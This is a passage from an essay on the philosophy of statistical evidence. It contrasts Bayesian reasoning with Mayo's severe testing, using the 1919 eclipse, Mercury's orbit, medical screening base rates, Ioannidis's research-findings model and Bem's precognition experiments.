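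In her response to Howson and Laudan, Mayo answers Duhem by arguing that scientists can find the source of an error without controlling every factor, as long as they can tell the effects of different factors apart. This works better for showing that an auxiliary hypothesis is false than for showing that a theory is false. To show that the Earth's rotation is slowing, astronomers needed a pattern that slowing would produce and other likely causes would not, and they found it in the apparent motions of the Sun and planets. To show that Newton's theory was false, they would have had to rule out every disturbance that could produce the discrepancy. In both cases they had to judge which causes were too implausible to test. Bayesians express such judgments as low prior probabilities, while Mayo treats them as background knowledge that scientists can question later if they have reason to.

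## General relativity: Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse

Newton's theory also failed to account fully for Mercury's orbit, and this time the astronomers who blamed an auxiliary hypothesis were wrong. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion, but the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found an excess, which modern measurements put at 43 arcseconds per century. He and others proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014), astronomers reported many sightings of Vulcan and searched for it during eclipses, but found no credible evidence of it.

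In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the excess in Mercury's motion from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. He also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight, which nobody had yet observed. A British test of this prediction in 1919 made him famous. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the theory the 1919 test supported, and about whether Mercury's motion, which astronomers already knew about, could support it at all.

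### The expeditions to Sobral and Principe

According to general relativity, starlight that grazes the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, roughly the angle that one inch covers at a distance of 1.9 miles. If light has weight but obeys Newton's law of gravity, it bends by 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein had arrived at this smaller figure in 1911, and the curvature of space in his complete theory doubled it. A third possibility was that gravity did not affect light at all.

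Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. On 29 May 1919 the eclipsed Sun would appear among the Hyades, a cluster with unusually many bright stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in northern Brazil, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to the island of Principe off West Africa. They photographed the stars around the Sun and compared the glass plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. The stars' positions on the plates differed by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

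The main difficulty was that the scale of the photographs could change. If a telescope's focus changes between two photographs, the whole image may grow slightly, making the stars seem to move outward even without any effect from gravity. This shift increases with a star's distance from the Sun in the image, whereas the shift from gravity decreases. Astronomers can therefore separate the two effects, but only if they measure enough stars at different distances from the Sun in the image.

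*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) reported results from three telescopes. Seven plates from a 4-inch lens at Sobral gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. At Principe, clouds spoiled all but two plates, which showed five stars each and gave 1.61. Sixteen plates from the other Sobral telescope, which had a wide-field "astrographic" lens, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers gave this result little weight and concluded that the other two confirmed Einstein's prediction.

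The astrographic telescope had been in focus two nights before the eclipse, but its eclipse images were blurred. By July it was in focus again, although nobody had adjusted it. The astronomers suspected that the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope. The deflection was 0.93 arcseconds if the distortion had also changed the scale by the amount they calculated from the plates, and 1.52 arcseconds if it had only blurred the images. They had no independent way to tell which was right.

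### The charge of bias

In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the results favoured Einstein only because the astronomers had thrown out part of the data. Earman and Glymour judged the astrographic plates and the Principe plates about equally precise, so they saw no decisive reason to keep one set and drop the other. They blamed Eddington, who admired relativity and, as a Quaker pacifist, hoped to reconcile British and German scientists. Later writers went further and described the episode as fraud.

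Eddington did not make the decision, however. In *Not Only Because of Theory*, Kennefick (2007) shows from letters and worksheets that Dyson's staff at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates, and that Eddington learned the 4-inch result by post. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and called the outcome "contrary to my expectations". Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results, which gave 1.83, very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to average in a result that disagreed with Einstein's value in order to get closer to it.

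The timing also counts against the charge. The Sobral observers developed four of the astrographic plates in the early hours of 30 May. Their note, printed by Dyson and colleagues, ends, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." Greenwich did not start measuring the plates until September, so the observers cannot have distrusted them because of the result.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, found a statistical mistake in the charge. Earman and Glymour compared an uncertainty of 0.48 arcseconds for the astrographic plates with one of about 0.44 for Principe. But the 0.48 is the spread among the individual astrographic results, while the 0.44 is the uncertainty of an average and includes systematic errors, which affect every plate alike. The comparable spread among the Principe results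 was only 0.22 arcseconds.

This correction doesn't by itself justify setting the plates aside. An average is normally more precise than the individual results. If the eighteen astrographic results had been independent and free of systematic error, a spread of 0.48 would have given their average a standard error of only about 0.11, and the plates would have counted heavily against Einstein. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody assign the plates an uncertainty of 0.9, but this is also a spread, and they concede that there is no reliable way to turn it into a standard error. The better reason for setting the plates aside is that the mirror may have changed the scale by an unknown amount, and averaging more plates would not have removed that error.

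Astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory re-measured the surviving Sobral plates in 1978. Dyson's staff had measured the astrographic plates only in the north-south direction, which lost much of the information about scale. Measured in both directions, these plates gave a deflection of 1.55 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.34. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 with a standard error of 0.11. The astrographic plates, which Dyson allegedly suppressed to save Einstein's theory, therefore support it, although nobody could have known that in 1919.

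### The odds on Einstein against Newton

A Bayesian can ask how strongly each set of plates favoured Einstein's value over Newton's. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Bayes factor depends only on how many standard errors separate the result from each prediction. Write z_E for Einstein's prediction and z_N for Newton's. Then

Bayes factor = exp[(z_N² − z_E²) / 2].

The Principe result was 1.61 ± 0.30. If 0.30 is the standard error, Einstein's 1.75 is 0.47 standard errors away and Newton's 0.87 is 2.47 away, so the Bayes factor is about 19. But astronomers at the time usually quoted the "probable error", a margin that the actual error exceeds half the time and that equals about two-thirds of a standard error. If 0.30 is a probable error, the standard error is about 0.45, the distances shrink to 0.31 and 1.64, and the Bayes factor falls to about 4.

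The uncertainty reported for Principe was a probable error. Dyson and colleagues call it one in their conclusions, and they calculated it by combining a probable error of 0.25 for the average with one of 0.14 for the scale. The editors of Einstein's collected papers also describe it as a probable error in their *Introduction to Volume 9*. Mistaking it for a standard error would matter to a sceptic. A physicist who thought Newton's value 20 times as probable as Einstein's should still favour Newton by about 5 to 1 after Principe, but the mistake would give a Bayes factor of 19 and make the odds nearly even.

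| Plates | Deflection | Standard error | Bayes factor for Einstein over Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principe | 1.61 | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 | 0.18 | 80 million |
| Sobral, 4-inch, error doubled | 1.98 | 0.36 | 95 |
| Sobral, astrographic, with Earman and Glymour's uncertainty | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Sobral, astrographic, re-measured | 1.55 | 0.34 | 6 |

The 4-inch plates provide nearly all the evidence. The exact figure of 80 million is doubtful, because it assumes that the bell curve is accurate six standard errors from its centre and that the astronomers overlooked no systematic error. Doubling the standard error reduces the figure to 95, which is still strong evidence. On Earman and Glymour's figure, the astrographic plates favour Newton by about 4 to 1, which would roughly cancel out the Principe result and leave the case for Einstein resting on the 4-inch plates.

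An error statistician would instead ask which claims about the size of the deflection had passed severe tests. On the Principe plates, the claim that the deflection is above 0.87 passes with severity 0.95. On the 4-inch plates, the claim that it is above 1.6 passes with severity 0.98, and the claim that it is below 2.4 passes with severity 0.99. These results rule out the Newtonian value but leave a wide range around Einstein's.

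### Which parts of relativity had passed a test

The eclipse impressed Popper because Einstein had taken a risk. Popper wrote that the theory would have been refuted if the predicted effect had definitely been absent. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, points out that a failure to observe the effect in 1919 would not have shown that it was absent, because the instruments could easily have missed it. The American astronomers William Campbell and Heber Curtis had found no deflection on plates from the eclipses of 1900 and 1918. Dyson and his colleagues judged the 1918 observations too imprecise to decide between the three possibilities.

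A success can therefore be strong evidence even when a failure would have been weak evidence, and Bayesians agree. If a test reports an effect 10 percent of the time when the effect is real and 0.1 percent of the time when it isn't, a detection has a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of the effect. A failure to detect it has a Bayes factor of about 0.9, which barely lowers the effect's probability.

Mayo divides the eclipse test into three questions that people often treat as one: whether starlight shifts by Einstein's amount rather than Newton's, whether the Sun's gravity causes the shift, and whether general relativity is right as a whole. The measurements mostly concerned the first question. Eddington also photographed a different group of stars at night with the same telescope. They showed no comparable shift, so the telescope probably didn't cause the one seen during the eclipse.

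Physicists needed separate arguments to establish what had bent the starlight. The corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, might have refracted it. Dyson and colleagues calculated that, one solar radius above the surface, the corona would then have to refract light as much as air at about 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, which would make it impossibly dense. The physicist Alexander Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the Earth's air, which then bent the light. Oliver Lodge proposed an effect of the ether, the medium that many physicists still believed carried light. Any such explanation had to account for both the amount of bending and its pattern. The seven stars on the 4-inch plates had shifted roughly in inverse proportion to their apparent distance from the Sun, from 0.20 arcseconds for the farthest to 1.02 for the nearest.

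Mayo sees nothing wrong with looking for an explanation that would save Newton's theory, as long as scientists test each proposal. Einstein's theory attributes the full 1.75 arcseconds of deflection to gravity, so his prediction would also have been wrong if something else had produced a large part of it.

The eclipse measurements provided much less evidence about the theory as a whole. Physicists now write the deflection as 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds, where γ (gamma) measures how much a mass curves the space around it. General relativity requires γ to be 1, and the Newtonian deflection corresponds to 0. The 4-inch result gives about 1.26, with a standard error of 0.2. But a rival theory can give the same deflection as general relativity. Will describes one that the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. It kept the flat space-time of special relativity, Einstein's earlier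 theory, and still gave the right values for both starlight and Mercury, so general relativity's two famous successes could not refute it. Later experiments refuted Whitehead's theory.

Einstein had also predicted that gravity shifts light from the Sun slightly towards the red. Charles St. John of the Mount Wilson Observatory in California looked for this redshift and reported that it was absent. Dyson and his colleagues accepted that his result, if final, would require considerable changes to Einstein's theory. They claimed only that Einstein's law of gravitation was correct for Mercury and for light, even if the rest of the theory had to change. This is close to Mayo's reading of the test.

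Later eclipse measurements were hardly more precise. Their results ranged from three-quarters to one and a third times the predicted deflection, and an expedition with modern equipment in 1973 still had an uncertainty of 11 percent. Between 1969 and 1975, radio astronomers measured the deflection to about 1 percent by observing quasars, distant and very bright sources whose radio waves they can detect near the Sun without an eclipse. By 2009 they had shown that γ is within a few ten-thousandths of 1. Physicists first reliably measured the gravitational redshift in 1960, using gamma rays in a tower at Harvard.

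A Bayesian can follow the same steps. Ruling out the corona as an additional cause makes the observed deflection less probable under Newton's theory, which raises the Bayes factor for Einstein's. The deflection gives a Bayes factor of about 1 between Einstein's theory and Whitehead's, so only the priors or other evidence can favor one over the other.

The two accounts disagree about whether the eclipse supported parts of general relativity that it did not test, such as the redshift. On the Bayesian account, the redshift must be at least as probable as general relativity, because the theory entails it. Suppose a physicist initially gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.90, Einstein's 0.05 and all other theories 0.05, including 0.01 for theories that predict Einstein's deflection. If the eclipse eliminates every theory that predicts a different deflection, the probability of general relativity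 rises to 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. The redshift then has a probability of at least 0.83. This calculation leaves out the only evidence about the redshift so far, which is St. John's failure to find it. For Mayo, the eclipse does not support the redshift at all, because it could not have shown that the redshift was absent.

St. John later reversed his verdict. Kennefick reports that Earman and Glymour attributed this to the success of the eclipse test. Movements and pressure in the Sun's gases also shift its light, which made St. John's measurements hard to interpret, and a Bayesian can argue that it was reasonable to let a well-supported theory influence the interpretation. An error statistician would object that a measurement open to this kind of reinterpretation could hardly have counted against the theory. Reliable measurements of the solar redshift came only in 1962 and 1972. Mayo's account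 describes more accurately what physicists had tested by the 1920s, but the Bayesian calculation would have better predicted what they eventually found.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

In his book *Theory and Evidence*, also published in 1980, Glymour used Mercury's orbit to raise a difficulty for Bayesians that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Bayes's theorem can be written as

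P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

Let H be general relativity and E the excess in Mercury's motion. Astronomers had known about E for decades, so by 1915 its probability was 1. A fact that is already certain is also certain given any hypothesis, so P(E|H) is 1 as well. The fraction P(E|H)/P(E) is then 1, and the probability of H does not change. Mercury's orbit therefore seems unable to support general relativity, yet physicists regarded it as one of the best reasons to take the theory seriously.

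Assuming that astronomers were only nearly certain of the excess hardly helps. If they gave it a probability of 0.99, becoming certain of it would raise the probability of a theory that entailed it from 0.10 to only 0.101.

Howson, who defended the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem, replied that the calculation should leave the evidence out of the background knowledge. It should use the probability that the excess would have for someone who knew everything else but had not heard about Mercury. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody give the excess observed at the time as 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century. Suppose the rival to general relativity is Newton's theory plus an unseen planet or dust cloud that could have added anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds, with every value equally probable. If 5 is the standard error, the Bayes factor is about 7 in favour of general relativity, because the rival's probability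 is spread over the whole range.

Bayesian statisticians usually work this way, calculating likelihoods as if they had not yet seen the data. But it is hard to decide what other knowledge to set aside. Without the excess in Mercury's motion, nobody would have had much reason to propose Vulcan, and Einstein might have settled on different equations. There may be no fact about what a physicist would have believed in that situation, so the range of 0 to 100 arcseconds is only a rough choice. Doubling its width would double the Bayes factor.

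The philosopher Daniel Garber gave a different answer. In November 1915 Einstein learned that his theory *entails* the excess. The usual Bayesian account cannot represent this discovery, because it assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Garber relaxed the assumption, so that working out a consequence can raise a theory's probability. This seems right about Einstein, but it does not explain why Mercury's orbit still supports the theory today. A student who first hears of general relativity together with its explanation of Mercury never makes Einstein's discovery, yet she has the same evidence. Howson's reply handles her case better, but it requires an imaginary prior.

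### Data used twice

Error statisticians don't have this problem, because error probabilities depend on what a procedure would have produced in other circumstances, not on when anyone learned the result. But they face the related question of whether data used to build a hypothesis can also test it.

Some philosophers say that data used to build a hypothesis cannot also test it, because the fit is guaranteed. But a guaranteed fit is sometimes harmless. If a teacher measures every pupil in a class and concludes from the measurements that their average height is 150 centimetres, her conclusion is bound to agree with the data. It has still passed a severe test, because accurate measurements would have given a different average if the true average were different.

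Astronomers could choose the mass and orbit of the proposed planet Vulcan to produce whatever excess they had observed in Mercury's motion, so they would have obtained a good fit whether or not the planet existed. Mercury's motion therefore did not test the Vulcan hypothesis, but searching the sky for the planet did. Einstein's theory, by contrast, had no adjustable quantity that he could set to match Mercury's motion.

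Einstein may still have used Mercury to choose the theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the excess from an earlier version of the theory and got about 18 arcseconds. He kept that version for a time but later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning it. If he would have gone on changing his equations until they gave the right figure for Mercury, the agreement was a weaker test than it looks. But he had other reasons for the final equations, and their general form left him little freedom to adjust them, so he probably could not have made them give 43 arcseconds just by trying. The light deflection raises no such doubt because he published his figure before anyone had measured it. This may partly explain why, as Will notes, Mercury played a smaller role than the deflection in early debates about the theory.

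Under the likelihood principle, how and when a hypothesis was devised makes no difference to the evidence for it. Mayo objects that a researcher can then always construct a better-fitting rival after seeing the data, a danger that grows when researchers search their data for effects. Someone in 1920 could have invented a law of gravity that bends light by exactly 1.98 arcseconds. The data from the 4-inch plates favor this law over Einstein's by a Bayes factor of about 2.3. A Bayesian would answer that such a law deserves a tiny prior probability, because nothing else recommends it and one could have invented a similar law for any other result. Mayo thinks this answer misidentifies the problem, since a hypothesis can be quite plausible and still have passed no serious test.

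For Mercury, both accounts rely on a guess about what would have happened in different circumstances. The Bayesian has to guess what physicists would have believed if they had not known about the excess precession, and the error statistician has to guess what Einstein would have done if his final equations had given the wrong number.

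## Screening tests: a positive result for an unlikely hypothesis

Nobody knows how often theories like general relativity turn out to be true, so physicists can argue indefinitely about their prior probabilities. Medical screening is simpler, because doctors often know how common a disease is among the people they test. Howson used a screening case as a counterexample to Mayo's account. In his example, a hypothesis passes a severe test but is almost certainly false.

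### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for it gives the wrong result for 5 percent of people who have the disease and 5 percent of people who don't. A doctor tests someone chosen at random from the population, and the result is positive. Many people who hear questions like this say there is a 95 percent chance that the person has the disease.

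The correct answer is about 2 percent. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the other 99,900, 5 percent also test positive, which is 4,995 people. So only 95 of the 5,090 people with positive results have the disease. A positive result is still informative. Its Bayes factor is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to about 1:53, which is still low because the odds started so low.

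People who answer 95 percent ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is. They confuse the probability that an ill person tests positive with the probability that a person who tests positive is ill. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. In *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Mayo's collaborator Spanos (2010) notes that people often stop making the mistake when they see the same information presented as counts.

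Howson argued that severe testing commits this fallacy, and he called Mayo's rule of inference "demonstrably unsound". The positive result agrees with the claim that the person has the disease, and if the claim were false, the test would have come out negative 95 percent of the time. The claim therefore seems to have passed with a severity of 0.95, although its probability is only 2 percent. A doctor who inferred disease from every positive result would be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

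A more accurate test would not remove the difficulty, because a critic can always imagine a rarer disease, however severe the test is. Spanos works through an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein in which only 1 in 50,000 healthy people test positive, but 1 person in 10 million has the disease. If the test detects 80 percent of cases, someone who tests positive has a 0.4 percent probability of having the disease.

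### Mayo's replies

Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, answered that error statisticians can also use a prior probability when it is a real frequency. They object to priors that only express someone's opinion. If the question is how often randomly chosen people with positive results have the disease, they will calculate the same 2 percent as Howson. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, shows that the founders of these methods agreed. Fisher, for example, distinguished problems where the data allow the use of Bayes's theorem from problems that call for a significance test.

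Mayo also denied that "this person has the disease" is a statistical hypothesis. A statistical hypothesis, such as "at most half of newborns are boys", describes the process that produces the data and so gives probabilities to the possible results. In Howson's example we already know every relevant rate, so nothing is left to learn about the process, and the 2 percent follows by deduction. Spanos suggests that a proper hypothesis here might be that at most 5 percent of the people who test positive have the disease. To test it, investigators would need data on many people, and the error probabilities would depend on how many, whereas the false-positive rate for a single patient is a fixed property of the medical test.

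Howson had anticipated this reply and thought it irrelevant, since the claim about the patient still meets the formal conditions for severity. Dethier sides with Mayo. He thinks that giving bad answers to questions its own rules exclude doesn't make a method unsound, just as failing on strings of symbols that are not sentences doesn't make logic unsound.

This answers the charge against textbook significance tests but leaves a problem for Mayo's broader account. Her own example of testing for strep throat also concerns one person, so she can't exclude Howson's patient just because the claim is about an individual.

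Mayo gave a further answer for such cases, using breast cancer screening as an example. Suppose an abnormal result is practically certain if a woman has cancer and has a probability of only 1 percent if she has no breast disease. If benign breast disease also produces abnormal results quite often, the claim that she has cancer has not passed a severe test, but the weaker claim that she has some breast disease has. Mayo reached this conclusion without using the base rate.

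She accepted that Howson could repeat his argument against the weaker claim if breast conditions of every kind were rare enough. In that case, she thought, she and Howson had different aims. A tester wants to avoid false reassurance, but under Howson's analysis the woman would be judged healthy whether her result was normal or abnormal, so no woman could ever learn from the test that she might be ill.

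This criticism is unfair to Bayesians, who can assign disease a low probability without concluding that the patient is healthy. In Howson's example, the positive result makes the disease 19 times as probable as before, and a 2 percent chance of a serious disease may well justify another test. If the errors of repeated tests are independent, a second positive result raises the probability to 27 percent and a third raises it to 87 percent. Mayo (2018), in *Power and Severity*, describes airport security in much the same way. Most alarms are false because few bags contain anything dangerous, so officers search a bag before drawing any conclusion.

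### Whether a good reason requires a high probability

Achinstein put the objection differently. He held that a good reason to believe a hypothesis requires a high posterior probability, so even if error statisticians commit no fallacy, he could not see what passing a severe test has to do with having such a reason. Mayo answers that scientists want to know how thoroughly they have tested a claim.

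Dethier thinks Achinstein assumed the point he needed to prove. Many philosophers hold that we want knowledge, and that a high probability is not enough for it. If you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets, you can be 99.99 percent sure it will lose, but most people would hesitate to say you know it will lose. A common explanation is that your belief does not track the truth, since you would believe the same thing if you held the winning ticket.

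Dethier connects this with error rates through the example of John, who decides to throw his lottery ticket away if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold. When he throws it away, he is almost certainly right that it is a loser. But sales have nothing to do with whether his ticket wins. If there is a 70 percent chance that sales exceed 10,000, he has a 70 percent chance of throwing away a winning ticket and a 30 percent chance of keeping a losing one. The two error rates add up to 100 percent whatever the chance is, so his method is no better than deciding at random. The error rates, unlike his success rate, measure how badly the method separates winners from losers.

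Medical screening has the same feature. A doctor who declared everyone in Howson's population healthy without testing them would be right about 99.9 percent of people, while the test gives the correct result for only 95 percent, but the doctor would miss everyone who has the disease.

Dethier concludes that error rates measure something necessary for knowledge, so posterior probabilities are not all we care about. This seems right, but it answers only part of Achinstein's objection. After one positive test, the claim that the randomly chosen person has the disease is probably false, and nobody can know something false. If tracking the truth is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, someone deciding what to believe still has to ask how probable the claim is.

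### Isaac and the town of Fewready

Mayo thinks base rates cause more trouble for Bayesians than for her. In *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012), she considers Isaac, a student who scored very well on a set of college readiness tests. Students who are ready practically always score this well, and students who aren't ready do so 5 percent of the time. But Isaac comes from Fewready, a town where 1 student in 1,000 is ready. If that frequency is the prior probability that he is ready, the probability after the tests is still only about 2 percent.

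If Isaac came from a town where half the students were ready, the same scores would give him a 95 percent probability of being ready. To reach 95 percent as a student from Fewready, he would need a result that only about 1 in 20,000 unready students achieve. Mayo thinks this is the wrong way to assess Isaac. She adds that the critic's analysis would favour "unready" whether he scored well or badly, so the claim that he is unready has not passed a severe test.

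Mayo calls the step from the town's rate to Isaac's own probability "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". Someone who picks a student at random in Fewready has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one who is ready. It does not follow that Isaac has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ready, at least if probabilities are frequencies. He is either ready or not, and he would be no different if his name had come from another town's list. Achinstein accepts this for frequencies but says he means reasonable degrees of belief. If all we know about Isaac is that he was picked at random from Fewready, then 0.001 is the reasonable degree of belief before we see his scores.

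We usually know more about a student than which town he comes from. A reader who commented on Mayo's 2014 repost of *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* pointed out that Isaac probably took the tests because he thought he was ready. If 1 in 10 of the Fewready students who choose to take the tests are ready, the probability that Isaac is ready, given his scores, is 69 percent. The frequency of readiness in the town may also be unreliable. Dethier notes that in the United States a person's address is a good proxy for race because of a long history of segregation. An admissions officer who relied on the town's frequency could let biased information about Isaac's neighbours outweigh good evidence about Isaac.

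Dethier nevertheless considers the example inconclusive. It should appeal to statisticians who choose whichever method suits the problem, though they would still want to know how often science resembles Isaac's case. A committed Bayesian can reply, as Howson did about Duhem's problem, that Bayes's theorem doesn't determine the priors, so it doesn't require anyone to use the town's frequency as the prior for Isaac.

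The example is also persuasive partly because it appeals to fairness. A college may have good reasons to require the same score from every applicant, even if it could predict readiness better by considering their home towns. Those reasons concern how the college should treat applicants, not what a score shows about them.

Another reader of the 2014 repost proposed a case without this complication. Tuberculosis is common in Alisa's population but not in Bob's. They have the same symptoms and the same result on the same test, and they don't differ in any other relevant way. The reader asked whether the result warrants the same conclusion about both. Mayo replied that one can sort people into populations in many ways and get very different answers. This is a real difficulty in practice, but the reader had excluded it by assuming that there were no other relevant differences.

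Suppose tuberculosis affects 10 percent of people like Alisa and 0.1 percent of people like Bob, and the test's false positive and false negative rates are both 5 percent. If both test positive, Alisa has a 68 percent chance of having the disease and Bob has a 2 percent chance. A doctor has good reason to consider treating Alisa while testing Bob again, even though the test is equally severe for both. Isaac's case shows that a group's frequency can mislead us when it is biased or when we have better information about the individual, but not that an accurate frequency is irrelevant.

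### Research findings as test results

In 2005 the medical researcher John Ioannidis applied the same arithmetic to research and concluded that "most claimed research findings are false". His model, which Mayo examines in detail, treats hypotheses like patients. A certain share of the hypotheses that scientists test in a field are true. A study of a true hypothesis gives a statistically significant result with a probability called the study's power. A study of a false one does so 5 percent of the time, if scientists use the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. Write *t* for the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Then

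share of positive findings that are true = (power × t) / [power × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)].

In a 2014 example from the pharmacologist David Colquhoun, scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With a power of 80 percent, they detect 80 real effects. They also get significant results for 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64 percent, are right. If the power were only 20 percent, they would detect 20 real effects and still get 45 false positives, so only 31 percent of the positive findings would be right. Small studies have less power, so they miss more real effects and their positive findings are less likely to be right.

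Ioannidis added a term for bias because researchers may exclude some patients or try several subgroups until a result becomes significant. The term is the share of negative results that such practices turn into positive ones. A bias of 30 percent raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 5 + 0.3 × 95, or 33.5 percent. The table gives the percentage of positive findings that are true in his model.

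| Tested hypotheses that are true | 80% power | 20% power | 80% power, 30% bias | 20% power, 30% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| 10% | 64 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 1% | 14 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Mayo agrees that selective analysis ruins the evidence, but she points out that Ioannidis guessed the amounts of bias. She would rather find out what a particular study did wrong than discount it because its field is suspect.

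### Drawing a theory from an urn

Mayo mainly objects to treating a scientific hypothesis as a random draw from an urn in which a known share of the hypotheses are true. Nobody has a list of the hypotheses in a field, and the share that are true depends on how one defines the field. Colquhoun counted the experiments that a scientist does over a lifetime, while Ioannidis counted the relationships that a field tests. Even if everyone agreed on an urn in which half the hypotheses are true, Mayo thinks it would repeat the mistake about Isaac to conclude that "this drug lowers blood pressure" has a frequentist probability of one half. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, conclude that these base rates are irrelevant to evaluating statistical tests.

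A high base rate can also make weak research look good. In 1966 the psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken analysed questionnaires from 57,000 high school seniors on topics such as family background, leisure activities and religious preferences. All 105 relationships they checked between these variables were statistically significant. In a field like this, researchers could pick out whichever correlations suited their theory, and most would be real. Mayo observes that finding them would not make the theory well tested. Bayesians can agree, because a correlation we would expect under nearly any theory has a Bayes factor close to 1.

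The model also allows only two possibilities, no effect and an effect of the size the study was designed to detect. In the water example from the first section, a test that rejects 150 degrees when the average reaches 152 has 90 percent power if the true mean is about 153.3. Dividing this power by the false-positive rate of 2.3 percent gives a factor of about 40 in favour of 153.3 over 150, and the model uses this factor for any significant result. For an average of exactly 152, the actual Bayes factor is only about 3. This flaw comes from recording results only as significant or not, and a Bayesian can avoid it by using the measurements themselves.

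The urn objection is harder for Bayesians to answer if they claim to know the base rate. Their best reply is that they don't need to know it exactly, and that ignoring it amounts to making an assumption about it. With 80 percent power, a 5 percent significance level and no bias, a significant result favours the hypothesis by a factor of 0.80/0.05, or 16. The hypothesis is then more likely true than false only if its prior probability was above 1/17, or about 6 percent. With 20 percent power, the prior has to be above 20 percent. Anyone who believes a hypothesis because of one significant result is therefore assuming a prior above the threshold for that test, and colleagues can ask what supports it.

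The same reasoning applies to replication, which Mayo considers the proper remedy. She argues that a scientist who has repeated a result and checked its assumptions can have good evidence for an effect even in a field where few hypotheses are true, because the strength of the evidence depends on the care taken and not on the base rate. But the base rate affects how much repetition is enough. If 10 percent of the hypotheses are true, one that gets two independent significant results at 80 percent power has a 97 percent probability of being true. If only 1 in 1,000 is true, that probability is 20 percent.

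This reply is strongest for questions about groups of findings. A journal editor who wants to know how many published results will hold up is asking about a frequency. Mayo herself accepts the screening model for choosing which of thousands of genes to study further. The reply is weaker for a single new theory, because nobody can say which group of theories it was drawn from, so a Bayesian has to defend the prior with arguments about that theory, as Dorling did for rivals to Newton's theory.

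Mayo also worries that scientists who took the model literally would test only safe ideas. Ioannidis advised concentrating large studies on hypotheses that were already fairly probable. Mayo doubts that anyone following this advice would have spent decades on prions, the infectious proteins that Stanley Prusiner proposed as the cause of mad cow disease. But the advice doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A low prior is a reason to demand more evidence before believing a claim, whether it concerns prions, precognition or neutrinos that travel faster than light. The decision to test the claim also depends on the cost of the experiment and on how much scientists would gain if the claim were true.

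## Precognition: significant results for a claim few scientists believed

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events that nobody could predict. Eight gave statistically significant results. Most psychologists had not believed in precognition before, and the article persuaded few of them. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) cites an older survey of 1,100 American professors, in which 34 percent of the psychologists called such abilities impossible, compared with 2 percent of the other respondents.

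Disbelievers could argue either that precognition is so improbable that these results were not nearly enough evidence for it, or that Bem's methods would probably have produced such results even if precognition did not exist. The second argument also casts doubt on a great deal of ordinary psychology. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* notes that the results caused distrust of the whole field because Bem had used procedures and statistics that many social psychologists use.

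### Nine experiments

Bem reversed the order of events in familiar psychological effects, so that people responded before the supposed cause occurred. In Experiment 1, each of 100 students looked at two curtains on a computer screen and clicked the one that seemed to have a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position at random only after the click. When the picture was erotic, students chose the correct curtain 53.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With other pictures they scored 49.8 percent.

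In Experiment 8, students saw 48 words, typed all they could remember, and then practised 24 of the words, which the computer had picked at random. They had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than of the others. To score each student, Bem subtracted the number of unpractised words remembered from the number of practised words remembered. He then multiplied this difference by the total number of words the student remembered and expressed the result as a percentage of the highest possible score.

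The table lists the main tests. The last two columns give Bayes factors calculated from Bem's published statistics under two priors, explained below. A Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect, and one below 1 favours chance.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Result | P-value | Bayes factor, wide prior | Bayes factor, narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 100 | 53.1% | 0.01 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
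| 2. Avoiding unpleasant pictures | 150 | 51.7% | 0.009 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 3. Faster response before a matching word | 97 | 15.0 ms | 0.006 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 4. Repeat of 3 | 99 | 16.5 ms | 0.023 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
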